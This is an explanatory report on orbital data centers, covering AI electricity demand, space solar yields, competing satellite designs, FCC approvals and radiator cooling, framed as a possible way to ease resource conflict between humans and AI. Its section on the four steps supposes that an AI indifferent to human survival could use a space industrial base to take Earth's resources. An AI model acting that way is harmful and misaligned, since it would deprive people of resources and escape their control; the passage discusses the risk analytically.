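# Moving computation off Earth as a way to reduce resource conflict with humans

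## The proposal and the steps it depends on

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of them, that carries AI chips, runs them on solar power and sends the results to the ground. Several companies plan to build them because they expect to run short of power and building sites on Earth. AI systems also depend on electricity, land, water and minerals that people need, so some writers think humans and AI systems might have less reason for conflict if computing grew in space, where sunlight is plentiful and nobody lives.

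### What AI and people both use

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a one-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. The energy used by the world's data centers is usually given in terawatt-hours, each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours.

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's central projection for 2030 was 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of the world's electricity. By November 2026 it had raised the projection to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, assuming governments follow their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Average draw was therefore about 55 gigawatts in 2025 and would be about 114 gigawatts in 2030 under the higher projection.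 A single 100-megawatt data center can use as much power as 100,000 households (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025).

| Unit of power | Watts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt | a thousand | One household, on average |
| Megawatt | a million | A thousand households |
| Gigawatt | a billion | All data centers together averaged about 55 gigawatts in 2025 |
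| Terawatt | a trillion | Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms |
| Petawatt | a thousand trillion | Earth absorbs about 120 petawatts of sunlight |

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that the world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, so data centers used about 1.7% of it, too small a share to suggest a worldwide conflict over resources. But that share is growing fast. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' electricity use rose 17% in one year, while total electricity demand rose 3%.

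The strain is also very uneven. Of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reported on 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, or more than half a gigawatt each on average. A town near one has to share power lines with it, and often land and cooling water too. Some local officials have begun to balk at approving more, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*.

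Whether residents lose out depends partly on policy. A new data center can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, but the IEA points out that it can lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed cost of the plants and the grid. The fuel also matters. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) summarizes projections that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centers in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union.

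Data centers also compete with people for minerals, though less visibly. They need batteries and advanced power electronics, which depend on critical minerals, and the IEA notes that some of the inputs come from a small number of producers, notably China. Data centers compete with everyone else for power equipment too. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and factories cannot keep up.

The remaining shared resource is the planet's capacity to shed heat. Nearly all the energy machines use eventually becomes waste heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Humans use 20 terawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight Earth absorbs. An economy that used a thousand times as much energy would release heat equal to about a sixth of that sunlight, and the climate would warm until the planet radiated the surplus away. This limit is far off at present rates of growth, but the researcher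 Carl Shulman uses it in an argument about how far an AI-driven economy could expand on Earth.

### From space colonies to orbital computing

The worry about heat is at least fifty years old. In *The Colonization of Space*, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) concluded that nearly all industrial activity could leave Earth's "fragile biosphere" in less than a century. He listed five problems the move would help solve, including pollution, the search for clean energy and "preventing overload of Earth's heat balance."

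O'Neill's plan would move people into space along with the factories. They would live inside rotating cylinders, the largest several kilometers across, with soil, weather and Earthlike gravity. The first colony would house 10,000 people at a stable point as far from Earth as the Moon is. The Moon would supply 98% of the colony's 500,000 tons, because bringing a kilogram from there takes less than 5% of the energy needed to lift one from Earth. O'Neill estimated the cost at about $31 billion in 1972 dollars, close to the cost of the Apollo program.

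O'Neill hesitated to claim that space could also end wars over territory, but he was hopeful, because he thought that much modern warfare came from "battles over limited, nonextendable pieces of land," and space would provide more land. Later writers apply the same argument to resource conflict between humans and AI systems.

O'Neill's colony, which he thought could be ready by 1988 at the earliest, was never built. He counted on cheap freight from reusable rockets built around the space shuttle's engines, which never got cheap. The colonists also needed something to sell, and in a magazine article O'Neill (1976) proposed that they pay for their home by building solar power satellites to supply energy to Earth. His 1974 paper mentions computers only as goods to ship up from Earth. He expected them to be among the few still worth shipping, since they are small and take a lot of labor to make.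 Trade is easier for orbital computing, because it only has to send data down.

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, adapted O'Neill's program into a kind of zoning plan. Marinova (2018), in *Inside Billionaire Jeff Bezos’ Plans to Colonize the Moon*, reported his view that Earth should be for homes and light industry, with much of heavy industry gone within 100 years. The Space Review's *Blue Moon and the infrastructure of space settlement* (2019) recounts a May 2019 speech in Washington in which he explained his reasons. He said that if energy use kept growing at its current rate, people would have to cover Earth's entire surface with solar cells in a couple of hundred years, and that they could either accept rationing or go where the resources are. Axios' *Bezos dreams of our space future* (2019) quotes him as saying that "all the polluting industry" would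 leave Earth, and he admitted that the work would take generations.

Computing entered the plan later and on a shorter schedule. In October 2025 Bezos told an audience in Turin that companies would build gigawatt data centers in orbit, probably in 10 to 20 years (Cosmic Log, 2025). He expected "giant training clusters" to come early. Training builds an AI model by running an enormous body of data through thousands of tightly linked chips, often for weeks. Inference means using the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question. A simple text answer now takes less electricity than a television uses in the same time, according to the IEA, but generating video or running an AI agent through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times more.

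Elon Musk's version is larger and sooner. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI. In a memo explaining the merger, quoted in Scientific American, Musk wrote that the world could not meet AI's demand for electricity on the ground "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment." He wanted to put up as many as a million satellites. Plans of this kind mostly use low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. Telecompetitor reported that Musk's plan assumes 100 kilowatts of computing for each ton of satellite and 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. That would require launching a million tons annually, and the capacity added each year would be nearly twice the average combined draw of all data centers on Earth in 2025. Musk sees a path to ten times as much. Both he and Bezos own companies that would sell the launches,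 which is a reason to check their forecasts against other people's.

### A proposal and a prediction

Musk estimated that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to do AI computing, Fortune (2026) reported. If he is right, companies will move computing there to save money, and any relief for people on Earth will be a side effect.

The economics blogger Noah Smith made a different kind of proposal in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), a write-up of ideas he had tried out on AI safety researchers at a Christmas party that December. The part about space appears in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, a post on Marginal Revolution, another economics blog. Smith addresses the fear that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, could find a use for all the world's water, energy, land and minerals and leave none for people. One of his answers is that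 such an AI might come to want very little. The other is that humans should reduce how far they and AIs are "in actual, real competition over scarce resources," and that speeding up the development of space is one way to do so.

Smith argues that space is suitable because it is terrible for humans but much less so for robots and computers. The two sides would value the same places differently, so they could divide them up. He proposes this as an addition to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and calls it only "one potential way" to ease the competition.

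Smith's recommendation doesn't depend on Musk's forecast being right. If orbit stays more expensive than the ground, Musk would be wrong, but Smith could still argue that governments should subsidize the move as a form of insurance. If orbit becomes cheap, companies would need no encouragement to move, and the only policy question left would be whether to speed them up.

People sometimes confuse both with another prediction, that capable AI systems will choose to leave Earth because space suits them better. Musk's plan does not depend on that. His satellites would belong to a company and serve customers on the ground, and the AI in them would be in orbit because the company put it there. The two motives also need different evidence, because a satellite that saves a town's cooling water is not evidence of how a superintelligent system would later treat the town.

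### The four steps

For the move into space to reduce conflict between AI and humans, four things have to be true:

1. Computing can run off Earth.
2. Cost or regulation will move it there.
3. What moves lowers the load on Earth.
4. Whoever runs the off-Earth economy leaves Earth alone.

Any of the four steps can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own support. If each step has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an argument can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is plausible.

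Even if launches were nearly free and every city refused new data centers, companies could not move computation to orbit unless the hardware worked there. Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that chips in orbit need shielding or error-correcting software to protect them from radiation, and large radiators to get rid of their heat. The start-up Starcloud has already launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one powerful AI chip on board, but its plans run to five gigawatts, so the doubt is mainly about scale. The hardware might also work for only some tasks. Inference might run well on separate satellites while training, which uses tightly linked chips, stays on Earth.

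Computers that work in orbit may still cost too much. Astronauts have used computers there for decades, but not to save money. Google's researchers, who are studying satellites that would carry the company's own AI chips, estimate that the price of launch would have to fall below $200 per kilogram by 2035 for the idea to make sense. Operators would also have to pay to replace the chips every five or six years. If enough local governments refuse permits for data centers on the ground, companies might move to orbit even if it costs more, though regulators could just as easily restrict launches.

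Even a cheap, busy fleet of orbital data centers might do nothing for people on the ground if it adds to computing on Earth instead of displacing it. If operators put 100 gigawatts into orbit and still build everything that the IEA projects for the ground, the load on Earth does not fall, and the rockets and extra chip factories add to it. Recent experience suggests that orbital computing would add to computing on Earth. The IEA reports that the energy needed for each AI task has been falling by a factor of ten or more every year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. People responded to cheaper computing by doing far more of it, and they may do the same if computing in orbit is cheap.

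Estimates disagree on whether data centers in space would be better or worse for the climate than those on Earth. Starcloud claims that a solar-powered data center in space could cause a tenth of the carbon emissions of one on the ground, but it compares this with a center that runs on natural gas generators. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany counted emissions from launches and from hardware that burns up on reentry, and calculated that an orbital data center could be about ten times worse than one on Earth, as Scientific American reported.

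Even if the satellites are cheap and work, and ground data centers close as orbital ones open, whoever owns the new economy in space could still want Earth's material or its convenient position. That owner could be a company, a state or an AI system. O'Neill's colonists were to be humans who lived by selling power to people on Earth, which gave them a reason to keep Earth in good order. An AI system that didn't care whether humans lived or died would have no such reason, and a large industrial base in space would make it better able to take what it wanted. Conversely, AI systems might be harmless but stay on the ground, where they would keep competing with towns for electricity and water. Someone who only wants to relieve power grids can therefore set aside whether the owner would leave Earth alone, at least while people control the satellites, but Smith's proposal has to answer that question.

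## Solar power in orbit and the designs built on it

Companies want data centers in orbit mainly for the sunlight. A solar panel there can generate power almost continuously, and chips on the same satellite can use it directly. This avoids sending the power to Earth, which has always been a major difficulty for space solar power, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers' plan for orbital computing.

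### Why a panel yields more in orbit

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about an hour and a half. On most orbits it spends roughly a third of each lap in Earth's shadow, so a solar-powered computer would have to stop or switch to batteries about fifteen times a day. A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids nearly all of this shadow. It passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so it is always above places where the Sun is rising or setting, and sunlight reaches it from the side.

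The orbit can stay side-on to the Sun because Earth is slightly wider at the equator. The pull of the extra mass there slowly swings the orbit around, and at the right combination of height and tilt, it turns by just under one degree a day, or once a year. If Earth were perfectly round, the orbit would keep its direction relative to the stars as Earth travelled around the Sun, so after three months the satellite would cross Earth's shadow on every lap.

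Sunlight is also stronger in orbit. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, compared with about 1,000 watts on the ground at noon on a clear day and much less the rest of the time. Over 24 hours of constant sun, a square meter in orbit receives 32.7 kilowatt-hours. A square meter of panel in a sunny desert receives perhaps 7 to 10, the higher figure if its mount follows the Sun. The panel in orbit therefore yields three to five times as much energy. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the same range.

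Google's researchers give a larger figure, up to eight times, but they compare the orbital panel with one at mid-latitude, where winter days are short and the sky is often cloudy. A company would build a solar-powered data center in the desert, so three to five times is the fairer comparison.

The larger saving may be in batteries. A one-gigawatt data center on the ground that runs around the clock on only its own solar panels needs 14 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night. For a run of dull days, it needs much more storage or a set of gas generators. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit a few hundred kilometers up crosses the edge of Earth's shadow only in the weeks around one solstice, for up to about 20 minutes per orbit. Covering that gap at one gigawatt takes a third of a gigawatt-hour, about a fortieth as much as the winter night. Forethought adds that panels in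 space can be lighter and cheaper than panels on the ground because they need no weatherproofing, heavy mounts or equipment to match the grid.

This saving applies only to an operator who would otherwise build off the grid. A data center with a grid connection buys power from other plants at night and needs no large battery of its own. The case for orbit is therefore strongest where the wait for a grid connection is long, and Forethought reports that the wait is now several years in many places. The operator also has to pay to launch every panel, so whether the extra energy is worth having depends on the launch price.

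Some orbital data centers would get less than the full yield. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice from the agency that licenses American satellites, shows that SpaceX applied to use orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator as well as sun-synchronous ones. A satellite in one of those tilted orbits passes through Earth's shadow on every lap, and would have to run on batteries for about half an hour each time or sit idle.

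### How large the array has to be

In orbit, solar cells with an efficiency of 22% turn the 1,361 watts of sunlight reaching each square meter into about 299 watts of electricity. Generating one gigawatt therefore takes 3.3 square kilometers of cells, or a square 1.8 kilometers on a side. The same output on the ground, averaged over day and night, would take three to five times the panel area, between 10 and 17 square kilometers.

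The orbital array would have to be somewhat larger, because cells have gaps between them and degrade under radiation, and some of the electricity has to run pumps, lasers and thrusters. If these losses take a tenth of the output, the array has to cover 3.7 square kilometers. More expensive cells with 30% efficiency would reduce the area to 2.4 square kilometers before losses.

A one-gigawatt data center in orbit would need more than a thousand times the solar array area of the International Space Station, which has about 2,500 square meters. Google's researchers think terawatts of computing could eventually fit in low dawn-dusk orbits. Each terawatt would need 3,300 square kilometers of panel, an area larger than Luxembourg.

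None of this has to be in one piece, and the main difference between the designs is how they divide it up.

### Separate satellites joined by lasers

SpaceX plans to give each computing satellite its own solar panels, radiator and chips. According to its FCC application, lasers would carry data between these satellites and to Starlink, the company's existing network of internet satellites. A user's request would go up to a Starlink satellite and then by laser to a computing satellite with available chips. The response would return the same way.

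SpaceX unveiled the first model, AI1, in June 2026. It would be 20 meters tall and 70 meters across with its panels unfolded. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) notes that this is wider than a Boeing 747. The chips would sit in the middle, and a loop of liquid would carry their heat to a radiator.

Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites on the same general plan. Each satellite can launch in one piece and unfold by itself. A factory can make identical copies, and when a satellite fails, the operator loses only that one. But a job too big for the chips on one satellite has to be split across several, connected by laser links that are much slower than the wiring inside a rack of servers.

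### Satellites in a tight formation

Google's Project Suncatcher deals with that drawback by flying the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby receiver catches more of its light, which lets the link carry far more data.

The Google paper describes an example cluster of 81 satellites, two kilometers wide, at an average altitude of 650 kilometers. Neighboring satellites would be 100 to 200 meters apart. They would form a flat sheet in the plane of their orbit. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the sheet would face the Sun, so the satellites wouldn't shade one another.

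The satellites could hold this arrangement without constantly firing their engines because each one falls freely around Earth on its own slightly different orbit, and all the orbits take the same time. Relative to the center of the cluster, the satellites move in ellipses, and the cluster stretches and squeezes twice per orbit before returning to its starting shape. Earth's equatorial bulge would gradually distort this pattern. The researchers calculate that a tiny change in the proportions of the ellipses would reduce the distortion enough that a satellite one kilometer from the center would need to correct its speed by less than three meters per second over a year.

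That calculation leaves out some smaller forces, such as drag from the thin upper atmosphere. The researchers describe the formation as much tighter than any previous constellation, and they would use machine-learning models to steer it and prevent collisions.

The cluster is a flat sheet, so the number of satellites rises with the square of its radius, and doubling the radius would make room for about 320. If each of the 81 satellites handled as much power as AI1, the cluster would total roughly 10 or 12 megawatts, about a tenth of the power of a large data center on the ground. Reaching a gigawatt would take 80 to 100 clusters.

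### Modules docked to a spine

Starcloud, a start-up with plans for up to five gigawatts, has proposed building a single enormous structure. Rockets would first carry up sections of a central spine and a large solar array. Modules full of chips, each about as big as one rocket can carry, would then dock along the spine and connect to shared power, cooling and data lines. The operator could enlarge the station by adding modules and extending the array.

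Five gigawatts would require an array about four kilometers on each side. Because cables connect the modules, the design doesn't need very fast lasers or precise formation flying, and it could suit the training of large models.

Google's researchers considered and rejected designs of this kind. No rocket now flying or planned could lift such a station whole, so people or robots would have to assemble it in space. A structure kilometers wide also has trouble dodging debris, and its frame adds weight and complexity. Assembly in orbit is a serious objection, though Google has a competing design to promote. Astronauts and robotic arms took more than a decade to assemble the International Space Station, and Starcloud's solar array would be more than 6,000 times as large as that station's.

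Starcloud seems to be starting with a layout closer to SpaceX's. *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026) reports that the company has asked the FCC for permission to fly 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing. That averages about 230 kilowatts per satellite, more than AI1 but far less than a five-gigawatt station.

### What has flown

Starcloud launched a small test satellite, Starcloud-1, in November 2025. It carries one AI chip, an Nvidia H100, which many data centers on the ground also use. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, less than a microwave oven. The flight tested whether a chip of this class works in orbit, but it could not test a power supply or a radiator on the scale of a data center.

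China's Three-Body Computing Constellation began with 12 satellites in May 2025. Forethought reports that they are operating and have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. So at least some inference can run in orbit today, though training a large model there would be much harder.

Other spacecraft use AI on the pictures they take. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2 identifies images that clouds have spoiled, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Processing these pictures on board makes sense because the data starts in space and the satellite can send down a short answer instead of a large picture. Starcloud also hopes to sell computing to other satellites. Such business could keep the first orbital data centers going, but it would barely reduce the load on power grids, since chatbots and most other AI services work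 on data that starts on the ground.

### What companies have filed and announced

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, for up to a million satellites. Starcloud and Blue Origin soon followed, and by late March *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) listed all three as examples of the new kinds of request the agency was receiving.

The FCC approved part of SpaceX's plan, now under the name Starmind, on November 25, 2026. SpaceX had asked for heights of up to 2,000 kilometers, and the agency allowed 500 to 1,002 kilometers. It put off a decision on the rest. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) gives the timetable that comes with the permit:

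| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Power at 120 to 150 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 0.12 to 0.15 megawatts |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 to 15 gigawatts |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 to 75 gigawatts |
| November 2040 | Up to 1 million | 120 to 150 gigawatts |

SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines. The FCC instead gave it seven years to launch the first satellite. Unless SpaceX starts early, it would then have to launch nearly 100,000 satellites in the following two years to meet the second deadline. The permit removes a legal obstacle, at least in the United States, but it is poor evidence that the satellites will exist.

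On December 1, 2026, the company and Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing unit for the Starmind satellites that they hope to launch in 2027. It holds 72 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, the same number as one of the company's current racks on the ground. Other companies' spacecraft may also use it (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

Nvidia wants the unit to have a third of the mass and volume of the ground version. GeekRadar points out that these targets exclude the solar panels, radiators and communications gear that the satellite must also carry. Nvidia also projects up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second. That is a peak figure for low-precision arithmetic that AI models can tolerate. A satellite that cannot shed heat fast enough would have to slow its chips down, so its average speed over a day might be much lower.

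Starcloud has money but is further from large-scale operation. Rising reports that it raised $250 million in August 2026, at a valuation of about $2.3 billion, after raising $170 million in March. It is preparing a plant in Washington State for Starcloud-3, a model sized for Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing. A Starcloud prototype is also due to travel to lunar orbit in 2028 on a spacecraft from the company Firefly, according to *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026).

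At the end of November, Blue Origin's plan was still an application, and the FCC was still reviewing the other orbital data-center proposals. Google describes Suncatcher as a research "moonshot." Its researchers have tested chips and short laser links on the ground, and they list prototype missions in orbit among the next steps.

### How much power AI1 would handle

Published power figures for AI1 differ. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) calls it a 150-kilowatt satellite, which could mean the total output of its solar panels. The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) gives 150 kilowatts as "compute power," which would mean the electricity for the chips alone. (Despite that headline, SpaceX had only shown the design.) Other reports put AI1 at 120 kilowatts.

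The 150- and 120-kilowatt figures might be a peak and a steady average, or total generation and the share that reaches the chips. Which is right is unclear from press coverage, and the satellite's dimensions don't settle it because both figures would fit the published design. At 299 watts per square meter, 150 kilowatts takes 500 square meters of panel and 120 kilowatts takes 400. Over a 70-meter wingspan, the panels would be about seven and six meters wide, respectively.

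The difference hardly matters for one satellite, but across a million it adds up to 30 gigawatts, more than half the average power used by the world's data centers in 2025.

The satellite's weight is a bigger uncertainty. Musk's plan assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, so AI1 would weigh only 1.2 to 1.5 tons, including panels and radiator. Forethought is much more cautious. In its slower scenario, about 1,095 Starship launches put 4 gigawatts into orbit. At 150 tons per launch, which Forethought assumes for a fully reusable Starship, that is 24 kilowatts per ton, and AI1 would weigh five or six tons. Every cost estimate depends on this ratio, called specific power, because a satellite four times as heavy costs about four times as much to launch.

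### Orbit and the ground compared

Starcloud-1 and the 12 Three-Body satellites together have very little computing power. At a generous 10 kilowatts each, the 13 satellites would use 130 kilowatts. Data centers on the ground averaged about 55 gigawatts in 2025, about 400,000 times as much. A single AI1 would roughly match the satellites' total, so one successful launch in 2027 could double AI computing in orbit without making a visible difference on Earth.

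Forethought expects orbital data centers to remain a small part of the total until at least 2030, unless AI capabilities change drastically. In its slower scenario, the 4 gigawatts go into orbit during 2031, after companies have built perhaps 100 gigawatts of new capacity on the ground by 2030. But it thinks much, or even most, of the new computing of the 2030s could go to space if Starship succeeds.

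SpaceX's building plans fit that timing. EconoTimes reported in November that Musk has said the company could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027. Matching that in orbit would take between 67,000 and 83,000 AI1 satellites, and the FCC's timetable doesn't require that many until 2035.

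## Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

An orbital data center that runs on one gigawatt must continuously get rid of one gigawatt of waste heat. This is harder than people often assume, because the cold of space helps only if something carries the heat away. Air or water does this on the ground, but a satellite has neither around it, and a vacuum is such a good insulator that thermos flasks use one to keep coffee hot.

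A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it. All objects emit radiation, mostly infrared at everyday temperatures, so satellites carry radiators, which are warm panels that face away from other sources of heat.

The surroundings aren't reliably cold, either. Direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from Earth and Earth's own infrared all warm a panel. According to *Predictions of Freeze and Thaw Processes of International Space Station Active Thermal Control System Radiators*, the effective temperature around the station's radiators can range from -112°C to 116°C, depending on the station's orbit and orientation. At the top of that range, a panel at 40°C would gain heat instead of losing it.

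### How much panel a gigawatt needs

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface emits:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, and A is the area of the emitting surface in square meters. T is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, so 40°C is 313 kelvins. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the ratio of the power the surface emits to the power a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. It is about 0.9 for white radiator paint.

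At 40°C, a perfect emitter radiates 545 watts per square meter (σT⁴). A flat panel with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 490 watts per square meter from each of its two faces, or about 980 watts in total. Radiating one gigawatt of heat therefore takes at least one square kilometer of panel, roughly a third of the area of the solar cells that supply the power.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted per square meter of panel | Panel for one gigawatt |
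|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 750 watts | 1.3 square kilometers |
| 40°C | 980 watts | 1.0 square kilometer |
| 60°C | 1,250 watts | 0.8 square kilometers |

These areas are minimums, because the panel also absorbs heat. Forethought assumes a slightly better paint and subtracts 137 watts per square meter for sunlight and heat from Earth. That leaves 633 watts per square meter at 20°C and 866 at 40°C, so radiating a gigawatt at 40°C takes 1.15 square kilometers.

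That subtraction contains a small mistake. Forethought assumes the paint reflects 91% of Earth's infrared, as it does sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, handles this correctly, and the correction lowers Forethought's figures by about 50 watts. But Forethought also leaves one face of the panel in full sunlight, where it absorbs 123 watts, and an operator can avoid most of that by turning the panel edge-on to the Sun. With both changes, a panel at 20°C would shed about 700 watts, a little more than Forethought estimated.

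Other estimates of the radiator area differ partly because they rest on different assumptions. In *Cooling in space*, Angeris (2026) calculates that a radiator near 60°C needs only 22% of the area of the solar array. This assumes an array that yields 150 watts per square meter, half the output of the 22%-efficient cells in the previous section. With those cells, the radiator would need 44% of the array's area if it emits from one face, as Angeris assumes, or 22% if it emits from both.

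Nvidia's Rubin processor draws 1,800 watts, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026). Radiating that heat at 40°C takes about two square meters of two-sided panel, the size of a single mattress. The 72 processors in one Kyber Galaxy unit would need 150 square meters.

### How hot the radiator can run

Because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, a hotter radiator can be much smaller. Peike Li, who writes about orbital computing, notes that going from 27°C to 127°C cuts the area to about a third. But the radiator has to be cooler than the chips for heat to flow into it, and silicon becomes unreliable much above 100°C.

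Turyshev calculates the chip's temperature as the radiator's temperature plus the temperature drops across the chip's packaging, across the metal plate that cools it, along the coolant loop and within the panel. Forethought reports that modern chips automatically slow down at 83 to 85°C and that liquid coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. This limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60°C, and the radiator can be no warmer than the coolant.

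Even within that range, running hotter may not help. Warm transistors leak current and need a higher voltage to work reliably. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that raising the coolant from 45°C to 60°C would increase the energy a Rubin chip needs for each token, or fragment of text, by about 29%. The hotter radiator would emit only 20% more heat per square meter, so it would have to be slightly larger to support the same output of tokens. They extrapolated these figures from the chip's published performance at 45°C, and nobody has checked them by experiment.

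A heat pump could get around the limit. It works like a refrigerator, using electricity to move heat from the cool side to a hotter one, so the radiator could be hotter than the chips. If it took in heat at 50°C and released it at 100°C, the theoretical minimum electricity needed would be 15% of the heat moved, and a real machine might need twice as much. A gigawatt data center would then have to generate about 1.3 gigawatts and radiate all of it. Its radiator would shrink from 0.9 to 0.66 square kilometers, but its solar array would grow by a square kilometer. Even a perfect heat pump would add more solar panel area than it saved in radiator area. Forethought also looked at heat pumps and judged them not worth the trouble.

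### From the chip to the panel

Li argues that the central problem is heat flux, or heat per unit of area. A Rubin chip gives off 1,800 watts from a piece of silicon smaller than a playing card, and the satellite has to move that heat to a radiator and spread it over a panel more than a thousand times as large.

According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), electronics inside the International Space Station sit on cold plates, which are metal plates with water flowing through them. The water carries heat to heat exchangers, which pass it to liquid ammonia outside. Pumps push the ammonia through thin tubes in the radiator panels, where it cools before recirculating. The station keeps the ammonia outside because it would poison the crew. A data center in orbit would have no crew, so one loop might be enough.

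*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that if the coolant pump stops, a 25-kilogram computing unit still drawing five kilowatts warms by 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. That is too little time to rely on commands from the ground, so the hardware has to cut its own power.

Leaks are slower but harder to fix. In September 2008, images of the space station showed that the outer sheet of one radiator panel had peeled away. NASA isolated the whole radiator, vented its ammonia and did not use it again until January 2025. *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function* (Rodriguez and Morton, 2026) traces the damage to a probable flaw in a tube, too small for the manufacturer's tests to detect. Gas seeped into the panel and built up pressure until the sheet burst, which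 would have taken only nine grams of nitrogen.

The station could do without that radiator for 16 years because its designers had given it far more cooling than it needed at first. A data center without spare cooling would have had to slow its chips.

Micrometeoroids and debris have hit all of the station's radiators, but Rodriguez and Morton report that no strike has caused a leak. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. The station has about 645 square meters of radiator, some of it in use for 18 years or more. In five years, the radiators for a gigawatt would get about 500 times as much exposure as the station's have had. If the true rate were one leak per 18 years for the whole station, the station would still have had a 37% chance of no leaks, while the gigawatt data center would have about 500 in five years. The station's tubes also have armor, which a lighter panel might lack.

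Five hundred leaks would be tolerable if each disabled one of the 7,000 or 8,000 AI1 satellites that make up a gigawatt, but much worse in a single large station with shared coolant. Turyshev concludes that even a one-megawatt radiator needs separate sections that the operator can shut off, which adds valves, sensors and mass.

Coolant can also freeze when the chips are idle. Ammonia shrinks by 10% as it freezes, and more liquid can flow in to fill the gap. When the ammonia thaws, it has no room to expand and can burst the tube. *International Space Station Design-to-Freeze Radiators* (1997) explains that NASA built the station's tubes to withstand this. Water freezes at a much higher temperature, so a data center that used it would have to keep its radiators warm even when the chips were idle.

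The paint is another weak point. Rodriguez and Morton note that contamination permanently reduces a radiator's performance, and NASA parks the station's radiators at angles that limit contamination. If a panel in full sun absorbed twice as much sunlight as when new, Forethought's 633 watts at 20°C would fall to about 500, and the data center would lose more than a fifth of its cooling. A panel edge-on to the Sun would lose much less. Fraunhofer's *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) describes using lasers to texture bare metal so that it emits heat well, which might reduce the need for paint.

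### Chips on the back of the solar panel

Another option is to avoid moving the heat far. In *keeping it cool mining bitcoin in space*, Todd proposes mounting chips directly on the backs of the solar panels that power them. Todd argues that the chips don't add any heat, because a panel never has to shed more energy than the sunlight that falls on it, whether or not some of that energy passes through a chip first. A thin plate that absorbed all the sunlight and radiated from both faces would settle at about 67°C. A chip can survive that temperature if the heat spreads evenly.

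Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin have turned this idea into a detailed design for AI inference. Each panel is 1.7 meters square and mostly less than seven millimeters thick. It has solar cells on the front, an insulating gap behind them, and a radiator on the back. The chips sit between the cells and the radiator and use about one kilowatt per panel.

The radiator is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box with a little water inside. The water evaporates where the chips heat it, the vapor spreads and condenses on cooler parts of the box, and a wick draws the liquid back. This needs no pump but works only over distances up to about a meter, so the panels have to be small. If debris punctured a panel, the satellite would lose one kilowatt out of roughly 16,000.

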